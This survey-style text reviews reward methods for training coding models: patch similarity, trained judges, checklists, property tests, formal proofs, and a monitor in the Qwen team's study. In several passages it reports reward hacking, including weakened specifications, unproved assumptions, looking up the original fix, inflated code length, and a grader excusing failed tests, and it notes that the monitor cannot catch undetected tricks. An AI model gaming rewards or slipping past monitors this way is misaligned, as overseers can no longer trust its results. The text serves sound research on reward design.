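Reading a program can reveal an unnecessary rewrite or a forgotten case that the tests miss, and it doesn't require a working environment. Some alternatives to test-based rewards rely on reading the code, while others still check its behaviour but without a fixed list of inputs and outputs.

### Similarity to the developer's patch

The easiest substitute for a test is to compare the model's patch with the developer's. In *SWE-RL*, a project at Meta, Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025) gave a 70-billion-parameter Llama model an issue and the relevant files and asked for a patch. A badly formatted answer scored −1, and any other answer received a similarity score between 0 and 1 from `difflib`, a standard Python library that compares texts. No code from the tasks had to run, so the team could choose from about 11 million pull requests, far more than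 any collection of runnable tasks offers.

The trained model solved 41.0% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. But the system wrote 500 patches for each task and used generated tests to help choose one, so this result is not due to the similarity reward alone.

To compute the similarity, `difflib` doubles the number of matching characters and divides by the combined length of the two texts. If the developer wrote `if n > 0: return total` and the model writes `<` instead of `>`, the score is 42/44, or about 0.95, although the condition is reversed.

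*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports better results when a language model judged whether the generated patch and the developer's patch meant the same thing than when the reward measured how similar their text was. Text similarity scores were especially unreliable below 0.5. Comparing meaning allows for different wording, but it still treats one developer's solution as the standard, as an over-strict test does.

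A static analyser, which looks for likely defects without running the code, needs no reference patch. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) compared rewards on models that refine a whole program at once instead of writing it token by token. One of these models scored 67.1% on HumanEval when trained with an analyser and 53.9% when trained with execution results. On the harder LiveCodeBench, the scores were closer, at 15.5% and 14.9%.

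### Judges that read the attempt

Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, trained a 30-billion-parameter judge to read the record of a whole attempt, including the agent's commands and their output. The judge answers YES if it thinks the attempt solved the task and NO if not. The score compares the probabilities of the two answers:

$$r=\frac{P(\text{YES})}{P(\text{YES})+P(\text{NO})}$$

Because the score can take any value between 0 and 1, it can distinguish between two attempts that both pass or both fail the tests. But the labels on the judge's training examples came from tests, so the judge learned to predict test results, including the mistaken ones.

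The judge also needed a lot of training examples. Judges trained on fewer than 5,000 could get worse at choosing the best attempt as the number of attempts grew, because each extra attempt added another chance that a wrong patch would get a very high score.

A judge that is good at choosing among finished attempts can still be a bad training reward. Two early judges improved scores by 4.7 and 4.5 points when used this way. When Shum and colleagues used them as rewards, one produced steady improvement and the other made training collapse.

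The judge that failed was worse at ranking correct attempts above incorrect ones. It was also badly calibrated, meaning its scores didn't match the actual chance of success. (About 90% of the attempts that a well-calibrated judge scores at 0.9 are correct.) The comparison doesn't show which fault caused the collapse. The poor ranking may have mattered more, because methods such as GRPO rescale the rewards within each group, which removes some calibration errors.

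### Combining tests with a judge

Shum and colleagues got their best results by adding the judge's score to the test result, which counted as 1 for a finished attempt that passed and 0 for one that failed. A passing patch therefore never earned less than a failing one, and the judge's score only affected the order of patches with the same test result.

This lets the model learn from groups in which every attempt passes or every attempt fails. But a correct patch that the tests reject still ranks below the passing ones. And if all eight patches fail and the judge's scores are nearly equal, GRPO turns small errors in those scores into full-sized advantages, as it can with partial credit.

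On SWE-bench Verified, the model trained with the combined reward scored 54.8%, compared with 51.8% for the model trained with tests alone. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved on three other benchmarks.

| Reward in training | SWE-bench Live | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and judge | 22.4 | 35.7 | 32.5 |
| Judge alone | 20.4 | 33.0 | 31.3 |
| Tests alone | 20.0 | 33.3 | 30.0 |
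| Poorly calibrated judge alone | 12.0 | 21.0 | 15.0 |

The gains over tests alone are consistent but only 2 to 3 points. The loss from the bad judge is much larger.

*R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) used two models to choose among 26 finished attempts at each task. One wrote ten tests per task, and the other read the attempts and scored them. Used alone, each method levelled off at 42% to 43% on SWE-bench Verified, while the combination reached 51%. The tests often failed to distinguish one patch from another. The scoring model distinguished them better, but the agent's statements about its own work could sway the scores. At least one of the 26 attempts was correct on 64.4% of the tasks, so the combination chose a wrong attempt on about a fifth of the tasks that had a correct one.

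### Lists of criteria

A judge can also work from a checklist for the particular task. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, had an agent explore the repository and write the checklist before anyone scored a patch. The criteria cover which files the patch should change, whether it does what the issue asks, whether it weakens tests or makes unrelated changes, and how the code is likely to behave when it runs. Each criterion has a weight *w* from 1 to 3. A second model marks it as met (*s* = 1) or not (*s* = 0), and the patch's score is the weighted share that it meets:

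$$S=\frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Raghavendra and colleagues used the scores to choose one of 16 patches that Qwen3-Coder wrote for each problem in SWE-bench Verified. The chosen patch was correct for 54.2% of the problems, compared with 50.2% for a judge without a checklist, 49.0% for tests that an agent wrote, and 39.6% for a random choice.

They also examined patches that passed the tests but scored below 0.7. According to GPT-5, 54% of the objections to these patches were useful, most often because the patch missed the root cause or an unusual case. The other 46% were redundant, too specific or otherwise mistaken.

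In November 2026, Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026), in *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, tested a version of this method on 7,291 patches from 15 systems. On an average task, a random passing patch outscored a random failing one about 83% of the time. A checklist cost about 25 cents and each patch about half a cent to judge. Three of their cases show what such a judge can catch and miss:

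- In django-14122, the issue asks Django to stop using a table's default sort order when it groups query results. One patch also stopped using sort orders that the programmer had explicitly requested. It passed every test, but a criterion caught the mistake. The patch scored only 0.083, though, mostly because of other criteria that were unfair or that the judge misapplied.
- In astropy-8707, a patch contained a badly indented line that prevented the code from loading. It scored 0.943, although running any test would have exposed the error.
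- In django-10914, four patches made the same change to a setting and nothing else. Three scored 0.76 and one scored 0.24. If these four formed a GRPO group, three would get an advantage of +0.58 and the fourth −1.73 for the same fix.

Neither study trained a coding model with the scores, so it is unknown how well these checklists for repository tasks would work as rewards.

### Property-based tests

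A property-based test checks a general rule on many generated inputs. For a program that compresses files, the rule might be that decompressing the result gives back the original. Nobody has to know what the compressed file should look like, so the test needs no reference solution. It may also try inputs that no developer thought of. But it covers only a sample of inputs, and a wrong program can satisfy a weak rule.

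*Option-GRPO* (2026) uses property-based tests to train a model to write code for unfamiliar software libraries. A program earns 0.1 if its imports fail, 0.3 if it crashes later, 0.5 if it runs but returns nothing, 0.7 if its output has the right type, and 1.0 if it passes the property-based tests. Software generates these tests from the library's type annotations, which state what kind of data each function accepts and returns. Among other things, the tests check that the output has a consistent type and shape and that repeated runs agree. A function that returned its input unchanged could pass these checks.

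### Proving a program correct

Formal verification covers every possible input. A developer writes a specification that states precisely what the code must guarantee. A program called a verifier then checks a proof that the code meets the specification.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, give the example of a function that searches a list for a value *x* and returns the first position where it appears, or the length of the list if it isn't there. Proving the function correct requires a loop invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass through the loop. Here the invariant is that none of the elements examined so far equals *x*. The verifier confirms that this is true at the start, before any elements are examined, that each step keeps it true, and that the specification follows when the loop ends. The proof covers lists of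 any length, so the function can't fail on an untested input.

This solves the coverage problem, but the proof is only as useful as the specification. Suppose the specification for a sorting program says only that the output *y* must be in ascending order:

$$y_1\le y_2\le\dots\le y_n$$

A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and a verifier would rightly certify it. Requiring the output to be as long as the input doesn't help much, because the program could return a list of zeros. The specification must also require the output to contain the same elements as the input, each the same number of times.

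Such an omission is much harder to spot in real software than in a sorting program, where it is easy to see. The median specification in SWE-Proof, a benchmark that adds specifications to the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, is 117 lines long. Gerek and colleagues report that the median developer fix for those tasks changes seven lines.

A model could write the specifications, but it would need a reward for good ones. *SpecRL* (2026) gives no reward for a trivial specification such as `ensures true`, which every program meets. It uses tests to reward completeness, so a specification could miss behavior that those tests don't cover.

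### Training models to write verified programs

Ma and colleagues gave a model a fixed specification and up to 20 turns with a verifier to write a program and its proof. The reward starts with the share of proof obligations proved, where each obligation is a logical claim that the verifier must establish. A complete proof adds 2 points.

The model could cheat by weakening the specification or by making the verifier assume a claim without proof, so an automatic audit checks for both. The model loses 1 point and the bonus for changing the specification, and 3 points for an unproved assumption. Either way, its reward is lower than for an honest partial proof.

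The table gives the percentage of unseen tasks that the largest model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, solved with a verified program. DafnyBench contains textbook algorithms and small libraries in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. The SWE-Proof programs are separate Python models of the behaviour that a repository fix requires.

| Task | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench, proof only | 67.4 | 76.7 |
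| DafnyBench, code and proof | 66.1 | 93.5 |
| SWE-Proof, proof only | 3.1 | 68.8 |
| SWE-Proof, code and proof | 56.3 | 100 |

On tasks that required both code and proof, a second model specialized in proofs helped during the attempts. Without it, the trained model reached 88.7% on DafnyBench and 87.5% on SWE-Proof. The results are also somewhat optimistic, because Ma and colleagues chose the best version of each model by its score on the same unseen tasks. All the SWE-Proof figures in the table are multiples of 1/32, so they may come from as few as 32 programs.

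When the reward was 1 for a verified program and 0 otherwise, the model reached 71.0% on DafnyBench code and proof, compared with 93.5% when it received partial credit. Partial credit therefore helped much more here than it did when it was based on the share of tests passed. One possible reason is that an incomplete proof may need only one more invariant, while a program that passes most of its tests may need a different algorithm.

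Ma and colleagues attribute the gap to groups in which every attempt fails, but this explanation is incomplete. On the proof-only tasks the simple reward did almost as well, at 75.2% compared with 76.7%, even though the untrained model's success rate was about the same on both kinds of task.

A verified SWE-Proof program is separate from the repository's code, so it doesn't fix the repository. In a further experiment, the agent had to write both a program to be verified and a patch for the repository. After training, 88.1% of the programs passed verification, but only 72.5% of the patches passed the project's tests, up from 59.6% before training. The proof didn't cover the patch, so the reward for the patch still had to come from tests.

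### The Verification Horizon

*The Verification Horizon*, a June 2026 paper from Alibaba's Qwen team, argues that no single reward is enough for coding agents. A good reward has to be cheap to compute, reflect what the user wants, and remain reliable when a model learns to exploit it. The paper argues that tests are cheap and fairly hard to exploit but cover only a small part of what users want. Model judges cover more but are easier to exploit, and human experts are too expensive. The team tried a different approach for each of four kinds of work.

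For repository tasks, it kept the tests and used a judge to remove tasks whose statements were unclear or didn't match the tests. It also added a monitor that read each attempt and reduced the reward for suspicious behaviour, such as looking up the original pull request. An AI reviewer regularly searched recent attempts for new tricks to add to the monitor's list.

Across three benchmarks, the model trained without the monitor passed 40.2% of tasks cleanly and another 28.6% with behaviour the monitor flagged. The model trained with the monitor passed 60.5% cleanly and 0.6% with flagged behaviour. The total pass rate fell from 68.8% to 61.1%, but far more of the passes appeared honest. However, the same monitor set the penalties and measured the result, so any trick it couldn't detect would count as a clean pass.

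For web pages, the team used a judge that read the code, looked at screenshots, and applied an average of 26 criteria per task. The judge ranked eight models much as people did, but its agreement with people on individual head-to-head comparisons was only 34% to 41%. When the team trained models with judges of this kind, the models learned to raise their scores by writing longer and longer code.

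The team then built a system that tests each page in a browser. A model plans a series of actions, such as clicking buttons and filling in forms, and software carries them out and records the result. A judge scores the recording alongside the code. Models trained with this reward scored higher on unseen tasks, and their code didn't keep getting longer.

For everyday programming, the team used 125,528 records of its company's engineers working with a coding assistant. A model labelled 3.5% of the engineers' replies as approving, 20.0% as rejecting and the rest as neutral. Training then made approved work more likely and rejected work less likely. The resulting model scored 59.8% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 54.2% for a model trained to imitate all the recorded work.

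An agent graded whole projects built from a written description by inspecting and testing the finished code. Early versions of the agent sometimes judged the code without running it, repaired bugs before grading, or excused failed tests. Better instructions raised the rate at which it picked the best of up to four projects from 57.9% to 67.4%, but adding more rules lowered it to 59.6%.

The team also used this agent to choose examples for a model to imitate. Training on 9,139 examples it approved gave a score of 23.5%, compared with 21.6% for the same number of randomly chosen examples. Training on all 19,050 examples gave 24.8%, so in this case doubling the data helped slightly more than filtering it.

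The paper concludes that developers must keep improving their rewards as models improve. The repository and web experiments support this, because in both, models learned to exploit the original reward. The other two experiments trained on examples collected in advance, so they couldn't show a reward becoming less reliable during training. The repository experiment compared having a monitor with having none, rather than an updated monitor with a fixed one, so it doesn't show how much the updates helped.

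### When training exploits the judge

The main objection to learned judges is that the model learns to exploit their mistakes, as it does with flawed tests. If a judge gives high scores to long code or confident explanations, the model will produce more of them, as happened with the Qwen team's web pages. DeepSeek avoided reward models for code for this reason.

A judge that is accurate at the start of training may become less accurate because training changes the attempts it assesses. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) found that judges of unfinished attempts could be sensitive to changes in the coding model or the agent software. A long training run also gives the model hundreds of thousands of chances to exploit a judge's weaknesses, compared with only a few when the judge is used to choose among 16 patches, and it reinforces the exploits that succeed.

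One approach is to require evidence that a computer can check. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) trains a judge for contest problems that can't earn full credit just by sounding convincing. When the judge rejects a program that compiles, it must supply code that generates an input on which the program should fail, and private checks score this counterexample. But the judge supplies no such evidence when it accepts a program, and if it accepts a faulty one, training reinforces that program.

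*Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) instead uses judges and incomplete tests only to reject programs. Finding a specific error is easier than establishing that there are none, so a rejection should be more reliable than an approval. A program that fools the judge avoids a penalty but doesn't earn a reward. The method depends on rejections being correct, which the paper says developers must measure rather than assume. Many tests from pull requests don't meet this requirement because they reject correct patches.

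Giving test results priority over the judge's score, as in *SWE-RM*, also limits the damage from the judge's mistakes, because a patch that fails the tests can't score higher than one that passes. But a wrong patch that passes the tests can still score higher than a correct one. Updating the judge during training can correct such mistakes, but only after someone notices them.
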